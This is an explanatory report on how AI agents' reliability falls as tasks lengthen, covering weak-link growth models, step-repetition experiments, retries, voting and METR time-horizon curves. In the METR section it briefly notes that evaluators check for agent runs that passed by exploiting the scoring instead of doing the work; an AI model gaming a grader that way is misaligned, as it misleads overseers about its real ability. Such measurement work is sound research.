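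Demirer and colleagues stress that these associations do not establish cause and effect. The data show that people use AI for neighbouring tasks, but not whether anyone checks the output between them. The tests are therefore better evidence that AI use clusters than that firms are already leaving whole chains unchecked.

### Products, minimums and partial substitution

These models differ in how strictly one task limits the others. Kremer multiplies the qualities. Demirer and colleagues require every step in fixed proportions (a Leontief technology), so output depends on the scarcest input, although success rates still multiply within each of their AI chains. A third option is to let tasks partly substitute for one another, with the elasticity of substitution, σ, measuring how easily they do so. When σ is zero, output depends only on the scarcest input. When σ is between zero and one, extra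 output from one task helps a little but can't replace another task entirely.

Suppose a workflow has three equally important tasks, two at 90% of their maximum and one at 50%. The firm can raise one of the strong tasks to 100% or the weak one to 60%:

| Way of combining the tasks | At first | Strong task raised to 100% | Weak task raised to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 77% | 80% | 80% |
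| Multiplication | 41% | 45% | 49% |
| Strict minimum | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| Partial substitution (σ = 0.5) | 71% | 73% | 77% |

The average rises equally whichever task the firm improves. Under the other three rules, improving the weak task helps more, and under the strict minimum, only improving the weak task helps. Multiplication gives the lowest output here, but improving the strong tasks still raises output. A forecast of what a better agent will achieve therefore depends on which rule fits the work and where the agent has improved.

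### Weak links in a whole economy

Economists usually assume partial substitution for a national economy, where people can respond to a scarcity in one place by changing what they do elsewhere. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use this assumption to estimate how much AI could speed up growth. They set σ at 0.3, partly based on earlier estimates of how easily machines replace labour. They also note that computers' share of American business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even as computing power grew enormously. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would probably have spent a growing share of their income on it.

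Suppose that machines become infinitely productive at work that accounts for a share *s* of the economy, and that nothing else changes. Total output is then multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ)).

Software makes up about 2% of the American economy. Unlimited free software would raise output by about 2% if σ is 0.5, and by about 1% if σ is 0.3. Jones and Tonetti estimate that making all cognitive labour unlimited and free would raise output by about 18%; they put such labour at a third of the economy. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports a similar calculation by Jones in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, in which replacing half of all inputs adds 19%. Jones (2026) observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times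 more productive.

These calculations hold the set of automated tasks fixed. In their full model, Jones and Tonetti let automation produce new ideas, which lead to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern of American business, annual growth rises only from 2% to 2.5% by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income in the model becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In slides for a May 2026 talk, Jones put growth in the faster scenario at 13% by 2040. The numbers are preliminary, and the historical share of automated tasks comes from asking ChatGPT to classify them.

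Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, argues that the model leaves out reasons to expect faster change. In the model, new ideas raise productivity across all tasks in a fixed pattern, but firms have a strong incentive to direct research at the task that limits their output. The model also doesn't distinguish ideas that improve AI from other ideas, so it can't represent AI speeding up its own development. Coey suggests adding a growing stock of digital workers, which could directly relieve the shortage of human labour, but does not model this.

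The blog Bayesian Investor accepts the model's structure but disputes how long human labour will remain a weak link. It forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, because it expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever tasks growth requires, including physical ones. It argues that σ stops mattering once the remaining weak links are things other than human labour, such as energy. It relies partly on METR's finding that AI systems can complete increasingly long tasks. But that finding is about tasks, mostly in software, that AI systems complete half the time. It is weak evidence about the last few tasks in a chain, which may need much higher reliability or a robot.

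### From output to trust

These models predict output, wages and which work firms will automate. None of them gives the level of reliability at which a firm can stop checking an agent's work, which also depends on how much harm an uncaught error does. In Kremer's model, the worst a worker can do is make the product worthless. But a refund agent that sends a customer's bank details to a stranger does far more damage than one that fails to issue the refund.

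A simple rule takes this into account. Leaving a job unattended pays, on average, if

f × D < w,

where *f* is the rate of uncaught failures on the cases in question, *D* is the average cost of one, and *w* is the value of the human time saved. If a refund takes $3 worth of a clerk's time and a wrong one costs $60, the agent may fail up to 5% of the time. If a failure costs $3,000, the limit is 0.1%. A firm that could not survive a single large loss would need a stricter rule than this one, which considers only averages.

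A failure can do great harm because other work depends on the part that fails. Jones argues that weak links may delay the benefits of AI but bring its risks sooner, since damage to one link can be very harmful. His example is a bad actor who uses an AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system. The same AI might add little to economic output while other tasks remained slow.

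The failure rate is also uncertain, and a test score gives only a noisy estimate of it. Kremer analyses this problem for employers who can see a worker's test score but not the worker's true skill. Their best guess lies between the score and the average skill of all workers:

log(estimated skill) = θ × log(score) + (1 − θ) × log(average skill),

where θ is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences in skill. Suppose an agent scores 98% on a test of refunds, comparable agents have an average true success rate of 90%, and half the variation in scores is noise. The estimate is then about 94%. The score suggests a failure rate of 2%, comfortably within the 5% limit for a $60 mistake, but the better estimate is 6%, which exceeds it.

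## Experiments that lengthen a chain of simple steps

A firm that uses these formulas needs to know whether an agent stays as reliable on longer tasks. Real tasks are a poor test of this, because longer ones usually have harder steps as well as more steps. Several researchers have therefore given language models a simple step to repeat, told them exactly how to do it, and varied the number of repetitions.

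Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of 100 five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the researchers supplied one word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the new total. The task required no planning and no outside knowledge.

The experiments covered seven models from two open families, Qwen3 and Gemma3, which answered without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first total right almost every time, but by turn 15 even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant 99% reliability per step would have taken 69 turns to reach that point. Qwen3-32B must therefore have averaged less than 96% per step over the first 15 turns.

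When tested on each skill separately, the models were nearly perfect at looking up numbers and at adding two numbers. Their accuracy declined slowly when they had to keep a running total of numbers they were shown, and faster when they also had to look the numbers up. Multiplying those two separate scores would have predicted long runs with hardly any errors.

### How a small gain per step becomes a large gain in length

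If a model has the same reliability *p* at every step and never repairs a mistake, it completes *n* steps with probability pⁿ. Setting this equal to a target success rate *s* and solving for the number of steps gives

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

Sinha and colleagues call H the horizon length, and it counts steps, whereas METR's time horizon measures human working time. For a 50% chance of finishing, H is roughly 0.69 / (1 − p), where p is the reliability per step, so halving the error rate doubles the length. A model with 99% reliability per step can do 69 steps, one with 99.5% can do 138, and one with 99.9% can do 693. All three would score within one percentage point of each other on a test of single steps. Sinha and colleagues argue that short tests can make progress look slower than it is.

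By the same formula, the model that can complete 693 steps at a 50% success rate can complete only 10 if the target is 99%.

The researchers also tested "thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. They gave each model many words at once and searched for the longest list it could total correctly at least 80% of the time. The last column here inverts the formula:

| Model | Longest list at 80% success | Implied reliability per word |
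|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 words | 99.99% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 words | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 words | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 words | 99.81% |

The implied reliabilities of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differ by less than a fifth of a percentage point per word, but the number of words they could handle differs by a factor of 18. Only the final total counted, so slips that a model corrected while reasoning do not lower its implied reliability. Without written reasoning, even a model as large as DeepSeek-V3 could not handle more than six words. Developers have since replaced all of these 2025 models, so the table is better evidence of how sensitive length is to reliability than of what agents can do now.

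### Errors that breed errors

In the turn-by-turn experiment, Sinha and colleagues also measured how often the model updated its previous total correctly, whether or not that total was right, so an old mistake did not count against later turns. This accuracy still fell as the runs went on.

The growing length of the conversation could explain this, and so could the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, and then tested turn 100. With an error-free history, the smaller models did worse at turn 100 than at the start, while the largest stayed nearly perfect. As the share of errors rose, accuracy fell further, even in the largest models. The researchers call this "self-conditioning" and suggest that it comes from training models to predict likely text, since a record full of mistakes is likely to continue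 with more.

This makes no difference in a strict chain, where the first error ruins the result, but it matters for work that can tolerate a few errors. For example, a bookkeeper who expects three wrong entries a month, based on an agent's average error rate, may instead get many months with none and a few with far more than three.

Thinking models from the Qwen3 family did not show self-conditioning. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong, perhaps because they worked out each turn without referring to their previous answers. The effect may therefore be weaker in agents built on such models. But Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from more realistic agent tests, and judged that about 20% of those in GAIA (research questions), 33% in WebShop (online shopping) and 48% in ALFWorld (household chores described in text) resembled self-conditioning.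 They acknowledge that these judgements are subjective.

A single wrong value can also persist without causing any new mistakes. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had the small model Qwen3-8B process and number 400 records in a row. Without interference, the model made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps. When Serval added 10 to one of the model's own numbers, the model kept counting from the wrong value in all 20 runs. When each later message began with the correct count, the model returned to the right number within two steps, also in all 20 runs.

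The perfect result also depended on clean input. When Serval put a block of irrelevant text before each record, the numbering went wrong in every run. Eight thousand correct steps on clean input did not predict even a few hundred correct steps with the irrelevant text added.

### Whether success falls at a steady rate

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine models in 10,664 runs on four synthetic tasks. The tasks were to keep several account balances up to date, track one variable among distractions, apply a series of edits to a short string, and follow a hidden chain of nodes by calling a tool that revealed one link at a time. For each model and task, the paper compared three curves for how success might decline as the task got longer. A geometric curve, in which the success rate falls by the same proportion with each extra step, fitted best in 28 of 36 cases. In the other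 eight cases, most strong models were almost perfect up to some length and then dropped sharply.

The best of three curves may still fit poorly. If reliability per step is constant, doubling the length of a chain should square its success rate. Four models' results on the tool-calling task allow a check:

| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps | 16 steps, predicted from 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
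| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% | 45% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% | 45% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% | 4% |

Three of the four did much worse at 16 steps than the rule predicts. The percentages are all close to multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests that each comes from only about 15 runs and is therefore imprecise. Still, a test that stopped at four steps would have given Qwen2.5-72B a perfect score.

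Within long runs, the share of correct steps fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last third. Mittal interprets this as a rising hazard rate, but also reports that the models rarely recovered from an error. Errors that persist would lower the later figure even if the chance of a first error never changed. Measuring the hazard rate would require counting, at each step, only the runs with no earlier errors.

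The models, which include GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, are also old or small by current standards, so their collapse within 16 steps is weak evidence about today's agents. Mittal's projections for longer work do not follow from the stated rule. Mittal gives an average reliability of 0.61 per step and projects 42% success over eight steps, but 0.61⁸ is only 2%. A figure like 42% could come from projecting each model and task separately and then averaging. A few nearly perfect cases would hold that average up while the others fell to zero, so it would not describe any particular agent.

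The same problem affects *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 open models on written arithmetic procedures. Average accuracy fell from 63% at 5 steps to 20% at 95. If every model had the same constant reliability per step, 63% at 5 steps would imply practically no success at 95. The average combines models that differ greatly in reliability. Few models corrected themselves, and counting a later right answer in the same output raised accuracy by only about 0.03 percentage points.

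The studies disagree about whether trimming the record of earlier steps helps. Sinha and colleagues found that models lasted longer when they saw only their most recent turns, whereas Mittal found that a shortened history made success fall faster. The tasks may explain the difference. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running total, which depends only on the previous total, so deleting older turns mainly removes old mistakes. Mittal suggests that in the other tasks, trimming removed reasoning the model still needed.

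Newer models have done better on chains of more realistic work than the series rule predicts. Wan, Nourian and colleagues at the software company Postman tested 19 models in *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) on requests to simulated web services, such as renewing an expired login and then fetching a reading. The models completed 93% of single subtasks and 74% of chains of 20, excluding chains that no model passed, or 61% of chains of 20 with those included. The success rate on the 20-subtask chains was 33 percentage points higher than the product of their subtasks' success rates.

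Part of the gap probably arises because the chains did not strictly require every step to succeed. Few subtasks depended on earlier ones, and the marking rechecked earlier work only where a later step needed it. Successful runs on the 20-subtask chains typically took 14 calls, fewer than one per subtask. In 77% of failed runs, the agent brought the system to the right final state but reported the result wrongly, for example by leaving out a reference number, so most failures did not come from accumulated errors.

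Other results are lower than the rule predicts. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), which covers 23,392 runs, the model Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks. From that rate, the rule predicts 33.0% for tasks about four times as long, but the model completed 22.2%. The researchers attribute the gap to agents persisting in their errors. But in a strict chain, one error already fails the task, so persistence alone can't lower the success rate. The longer tasks probably also had harder steps.

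Steps can become harder even in a carefully controlled chain. In Serval's experiment, the model also had to recognise records it had seen before. Its error rate on this task rose from about 0.2% per step in the first half of a run to 1.1% in the second. Only the second half could contain repeats from 300 steps earlier, and the model also began to report new records as old ones. It did not get worse at recognising records from 5 or 40 steps earlier.

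Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, used a chain in which every step matters. They had OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a function that turns a text into a fixed-length code, through 196 tool calls. The tools did the arithmetic, and the model had to carry four large numbers correctly from each call to the next. In the main set of runs, 34 reached an answer and 21 of those (62%) were correct, which corresponds to about 99.75% reliability per call. Another 71 runs, including some that the researchers abandoned during development, produced no code. If all of them count as failures, the success rate is 20%.

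Some failures followed a pattern. The calculation has 64 rounds, and in seven long runs the model skipped exactly rounds 40 to 47. Random slips would not produce this pattern, and a program that counted the rounds would catch it.

### Retrying after a detected error

Suppose a check detects a share *d* of an agent's errors, and the agent then tries the step once more with the same chance of success. The step ends correctly if the first attempt is right, or if it is wrong, the check notices and the second attempt is right:

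p + (1 − p) × d × p.

With 95% reliability and 90% detection, this is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.95, or 99.3%. Over 50 steps, the chance of success rises from 8% to about 70%. If the agent can keep retrying until the check passes, the undetected errors set the limit:

| Share of errors the check detects | 50 steps, one retry | 50 steps, unlimited retries |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8% | 8% |
| 50% | 26% | 27% |
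| 90% | 70% | 77% |
| 100% | 88% | 100% |

Better detection therefore helps more than extra retries. False alarms reduce the benefit, because the agent may replace a right answer with a wrong one. If the check also rejects 10% of correct steps, a single retry gives a 55% success rate over 50 steps instead of 70%.

If the agent would repeat its error, retrying doesn't help, but the check is still useful because the agent can stop and call a person. If the check catches 90% of errors and the agent doesn't retry, it would stop in about 90% of 50-step runs, finish correctly in 8% and finish wrongly in 2%.

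Finding a check that detects 90% of errors is harder, and an agent's own judgement is often not enough. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) reports that models correcting their own reasoning without outside evidence do not reliably become more accurate, and sometimes become less accurate. Sinha and colleagues asked models to recheck their totals at every turn, with mixed results. Some models ran out of room for text sooner, and others made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

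The check must also find the error while the agent can still repair it. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) tested six leading models as judges of completed runs. They were fairly good at telling whether a run had failed, scoring about 88% for command-line tasks and 70% for software engineering on a combined measure of missed failures and false alarms. Finding where the run went wrong was much harder. In software engineering, two of the judges, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.5, identified the exact place less than 20% of the time. Errors in locating the fault were largest on the longest runs.

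An agent that can retry the faulty step needs about 52 step attempts to get through a 50-step chain. If it learns only that the whole run failed and has to start again, it needs 13 full runs on average, or about 650 step attempts, even with a perfect final check.

### Voting until one answer leads

An agent that has no way to check its answers can instead do each step several times and compare the results. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, ask a model the same question repeatedly until one answer is *k* votes ahead. To simplify the analysis, they assume the model gives the right answer with probability *p* and otherwise gives the same wrong answer each time, which is the worst case for voting.

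Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer *k* ahead. It contains *k* more right votes than wrong ones. Swapping every vote produces a sequence that ends with the wrong answer *k* ahead, and its probability is smaller by a factor of ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ. Since every winning sequence has one such mirror image, the chance of a wrong result divided by the chance of a right one is the same factor. The two chances add up to one, so the right answer wins with probability

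1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

For a step with 95% reliability, the results are these:

| Lead required | Reliability of the step | Success over 50 steps | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 8% | 1 |
| 2 | 99.7% | 87% | 2.2 |
| 3 | 99.99% | 99.3% | 3.3 |

Requiring a lead of one more vote makes an error about 19 times rarer. A chain 19 times as long therefore needs a lead only one vote larger, so the required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps.

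This works only if the right answer is the more likely one and the votes are independent. If the model is right only 40% of the time and usually makes the same mistake, requiring a lead of three votes lowers its reliability to 23%. In a workflow with one such step, voting would make that step less reliable while perfecting the easy ones.

### A million moves without an error

Meyerson and colleagues tested their method on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that does not write out long reasoning, and required a lead of three votes. The system made every move correctly.

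Each vote came from a separate call to the model, which received only the previous move, the current position and the instructions, and returned the next move and the resulting position. This kept old mistakes out of its input. The model's error rate was roughly one in 1,000, so a single pass would have contained about a thousand errors. With independent votes and a three-vote lead, the formula gives a 99.9% chance of a flawless run.

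The votes were not fully independent. The first two votes on a step were both wrong more often than chance would predict, especially when the answers were long or badly formatted. The system discarded such answers, which removed many of the shared errors. One step still took 18 votes. The model treated the bottom disk on a peg as the top one in the wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues reproduce for that step.

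Sinha and colleagues found only a small benefit from voting on the running totals in their experiment. The model continued from a long shared history, which may have led its votes to repeat the same mistakes.

Every prompt gave the model the strategy for solving the puzzle. If the last move did not involve the smallest disk, the model was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it was to make the only legal move that left the smallest disk in place. These two rules determine the whole solution, and a short computer program could follow them. Meyerson and colleagues say they set out to test execution and leave finding a strategy to later work. The experiment therefore shows that a long chain can succeed when someone has already divided the work into small steps that the model usually gets right.

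Many jobs are not divided this way. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) lengthened tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots, and collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude 4 models. As the tasks grew longer, planning mistakes and forgotten instructions became the main causes of failure. Voting on each small action would not correct a bad plan given to all the voters.

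In the puzzle, a wrong vote also had no consequences, because the system made each move only after voting on it. A refund agent can likewise vote on the amount before it pays. Retrying the payment is riskier, because the bank could treat the retry as a new refund and pay the customer twice. Conventional software often guards against this by attaching an identifying key to a request so that the recipient can recognise a repeat. But an agent composes its request anew each time, as Wang and colleagues point out in their study of 95 failed runs, so the retry may differ from the original and the key may not match.

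## Benchmark measurements: how success falls as tasks get longer

Unlike the disk puzzle, most jobs don't have a fixed list of moves. Nobody can say in advance, for example, how many steps it will take to find a bug in a large program. To compare such jobs, evaluators usually measure their length by the time a skilled person needs. The best-known measure of this kind is METR's time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) by Kwa and colleagues.

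### From working time to a horizon

METR measures a task's length by timing hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They have about five years' experience on average and get the same instructions as the agent. The length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a statistical reanalysis of 228 tasks and 26 AI models, reports that METR had no usable human times for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead.

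METR then runs each agent six to eight times on every task. A program marks each run as a pass or a fail, and staff look for runs in which the agent passed by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the work.

Finally, METR fits a curve to each agent's results. In the form that METR (2026) gives, the predicted success rate on a task of length *t* is equivalent to

success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β).

When *t* equals *h*, this is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The second number, β, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The curve is logistic in the logarithm of time, which means that going from 10 minutes to 20 counts as the same change as going from 5 hours to 10. The horizon for any other success rate *p* follows from the same two numbers:

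h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

For 80% success, the term in the first bracket is 1/4. The 80% horizon is therefore a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1, and about a tenth if β is 0.6.

A two-hour horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, not by how long the agent works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

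### From one hour to a working week

In early 2025 the best model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Later that year, GPT-5 reached a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that by March 2026 the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because Opus 4.6 solved most of the tasks, and few of the rest were long enough to show the length at which it starts to fail often. No task in the suite was longer than 30 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

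METR has since added longer tasks, in an update published on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

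The update also included tasks that no program can grade. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A time horizon of a working week on checkable tasks is therefore weak evidence that a model can do a week of work that depends on judgement.

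### How far the estimate moves

The estimates depend heavily on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although the models had not changed (METR, 2026). Leaving out the tasks that anyone can read online cuts the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to about 7. Nearly all of that drop comes from a handful of machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on these tasks.

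The fitted curve can also lower a model's 50% horizon when the model does better on short tasks. METR altered the results for Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, and its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The model had actually failed a few very easy tasks, and fitting those failures required a shallower curve, which predicted more success on long tasks. Removing the failures made the curve steeper and almost doubled the 80% horizon, to just over two hours.

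The human times are noisy too. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert guesses within a factor of four. The longest tasks in the suite probably rank as longest partly because someone overestimated their length. Correcting for this might lower the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%, though METR stresses that the correction is very uncertain. METR also counts only successful human attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that accounting for failed attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%.

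Estimates of how fast time horizons grow are more reliable than estimates of the horizons themselves. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time changed by at most 10%, because an error that makes every task look twice as long doubles every horizon without changing how fast they grow. This helps people tracking the speed of progress, but someone deciding which jobs to give an agent this month needs to know the current horizon.

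The level also applies only to tasks like METR's. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at 80% success with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own internal research work. The horizons, which Naam's sources extrapolated from a general index of AI capability, are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Extrapolation may account for part of these gaps, so they are a critic's estimate of the problem's size more than a measurement.

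### A half-life for agents

METR's curve describes the results without explaining them. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple mechanism. Suppose that for every minute of human working time a task contains, the agent runs the same small risk of ruining it. Divide a task of length *t* into *n* equal pieces, each with a failure probability of λt/n. The chance of getting through all of them is

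(1 − λt/n)^n,

which approaches e^(−λt) as the pieces get smaller. This is the series rule from reliability engineering, applied to minutes instead of steps. Since success is one half when *t* equals the 50% horizon, T50, the formula becomes

S(t) = 2^(−t/T50).

The 50% horizon is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive atom. Doubling a task's length squares the agent's success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

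To find the horizon for another success rate *p*, set S(t) equal to *p* and solve for *t*:

Tp = T50 × ln(p) / ln(0.5).

The 80% horizon is about 1/3 of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about 1/7, the 99% horizon about 1/70 and the 99.9% horizon about 1/700. An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours could therefore do tasks of about 14 minutes at 99% reliability.

Ord compared this curve with METR's results for six agents and judged that it fitted about as well as the logistic curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the measured 80% horizon was 0.25 times the 50% horizon. The predicted ratio was 0.32, and the difference was within the noise. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that the agent must all get right, and that agents of the time seldom recovered from mistakes. He also called for a proper statistical test.

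Human success fell more slowly with task length than a constant hazard would predict. Ord read off METR's chart that it was about 50% at 1.5 hours and still above 20% at 12 hours, where a constant hazard would leave only 0.4%. (Ord gives 6.25% because he halves the success rate each time the task length doubles, but his own rule squares it.) People may be better at repairing early mistakes. But the chart also pools people of different ability, and the more able ones would keep the average up on long tasks even if each person had a constant hazard.

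### A hazard that seems to fall

Hamilton (2026) ran the test with a Weibull curve, which engineers and medical statisticians use when the risk of failure changes over time. It adds a shape parameter, *k*:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T50)^k).

When *k* is 1, this is Ord's curve. The hazard rises with length if *k* is above 1, as it does for a part that wears out, and falls if *k* is below 1. When *k* is 0.7, for example, each doubling of length lowers the hazard by about a fifth.

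Hamilton found a *k* below 1 for every model. The leading models clustered between 0.6 and 0.9, while the value for people was 0.37. Newer models had a lower hazard overall, but their *k* was no different from that of older models.

This changed Ord's mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he wrote that agents probably do not have a constant hazard. He was convinced because *k* was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well.

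Choosing between the Weibull and METR's logistic curve is harder, since each has two parameters. Each curve fitted better for seven of the 14 language models Hamilton compared. A combined comparison using the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards fit and penalises extra parameters, slightly favoured the logistic. METR instead fitted each curve with one family of tasks left out, then used it to predict the results on that family. The Weibull predicted about as well as the ordinary logistic, and a logistic curve with the same steepness for all models predicted best.

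### Where the curves part

The curves are hard to tell apart because they nearly coincide where data are plentiful. The table below gives the longest task an agent could do at each success rate if its 50% horizon were 16 hours. The Weibull curve has a shape parameter of 0.7, and the logistic curve is equally steep at its midpoint.

| Required success rate | Constant hazard | Logistic | Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
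| 40% | 21.2 hours | 24.3 hours | 23.8 hours |
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 60% | 11.8 hours | 10.5 hours | 10.3 hours |
| 80% | 5.2 hours | 3.8 hours | 3.2 hours |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 8 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 99.9% | 83 seconds | 47 seconds | 5 seconds |

With a Weibull shape of 0.7, the 99% horizon is about 1/420 of the 50% horizon instead of 1/70. Ord notes that in Hamilton's fits, the Weibull's 99% horizon was a twentieth of the logistic's. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible in advance, but he calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

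None of these curves deserves much trust this far from the data. For people, a 50% horizon of 1.5 hours and Hamilton's shape parameter of 0.37 would imply a 99% horizon of about a twentieth of a second, but skilled professionals can plainly do longer tasks than that with 99% reliability.

The choice of curve matters most for work that consists of many short jobs. METR does not count such work as long. In its terms, solving 1,000 one-hour maths problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could share it out. A month of refunds is work of this kind. A firm that reads a 16-hour horizon as permission to leave an agent alone with 16 hours of refunds has misunderstood the measure. For a batch in which everything must be right, the relevant figure is the success rate on one short job, raised to the number of jobs. For 100 five-minute tasks drawn at random from a suite like METR's,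 the three curves in the table give these chances of a flawless batch:

| Curve | Success on one five-minute task | All 100 right |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 99.6% | 70% |
| Logistic | 99.4% | 55% |
| Weibull | 98.3% | 17% |

All three describe an agent with the same 50% horizon.

METR does not publish 99% horizons, partly because measuring them would take many more tasks. Showing 99% reliability at a given task length takes about 300 different tasks of that length, all completed without a failure. METR's whole suite had fewer than 300 tasks, ranging from a second to more than 20 hours. Repeating the same tasks would not solve this, because the agent may fail on kinds of tasks that the suite lacks. Hamilton estimates that telling the two curves apart at failure rates around one in 10,000 would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks.

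The tasks would also have to be nearly free of faults. If 2% are broken or unfairly marked, even a perfect agent scores 98%, and its 99% horizon comes out as zero. The tasks would have to be very short too, which makes them harder to design and human completion times harder to measure.

METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar rate, because the 50% and 80% horizons have done so. But it estimates both from the same two-parameter curve, so their similar growth mainly shows that the curve's steepness has stayed about the same. It doesn't show how long the 99% horizon is now. Some reliability levels may have no horizon at all. In one variant of its analysis, METR assumed that agents fail one in 200 of even the easiest tasks, which means they would not reach 99.9% reliability on tasks of any length.

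### Ten open models on 396 tasks

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou looked at length more directly by sorting tasks into four groups. They wrote 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, with 33 tasks for each combination of subject and length. Ten open models attempted each task three times in each of two set-ups, for 23,392 completed runs. These are average success rates in the simpler set-up, in which the model alternates between reasoning and using a tool:

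| Model | Up to 5 minutes | 5–30 minutes | 30–120 minutes | Over 120 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of ten models | 76% | 60% | 51% | 52% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 93% | 93% | 85% | 80% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 95% | 90% | 79% | 67% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75% | 44% | 37% | 55% |
| Qwen3 30B | 76% | 47% | 22% | 34% |

Scores on short tasks poorly predicted scores on longer ones. GLM-4.5 Air scored highest of the ten models on the shortest tasks but fourth on the longest. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 30B scored one percentage point apart on the shortest tasks and 20 points apart on the longest.

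Khanal and colleagues conclude that success declines faster than the product rule predicts. They treat tasks in the second group as twice as long as those in the first, and tasks in the third as four times as long. On that basis, six of the ten models did worse than predicted in the second group, but eight did better than predicted in the third.

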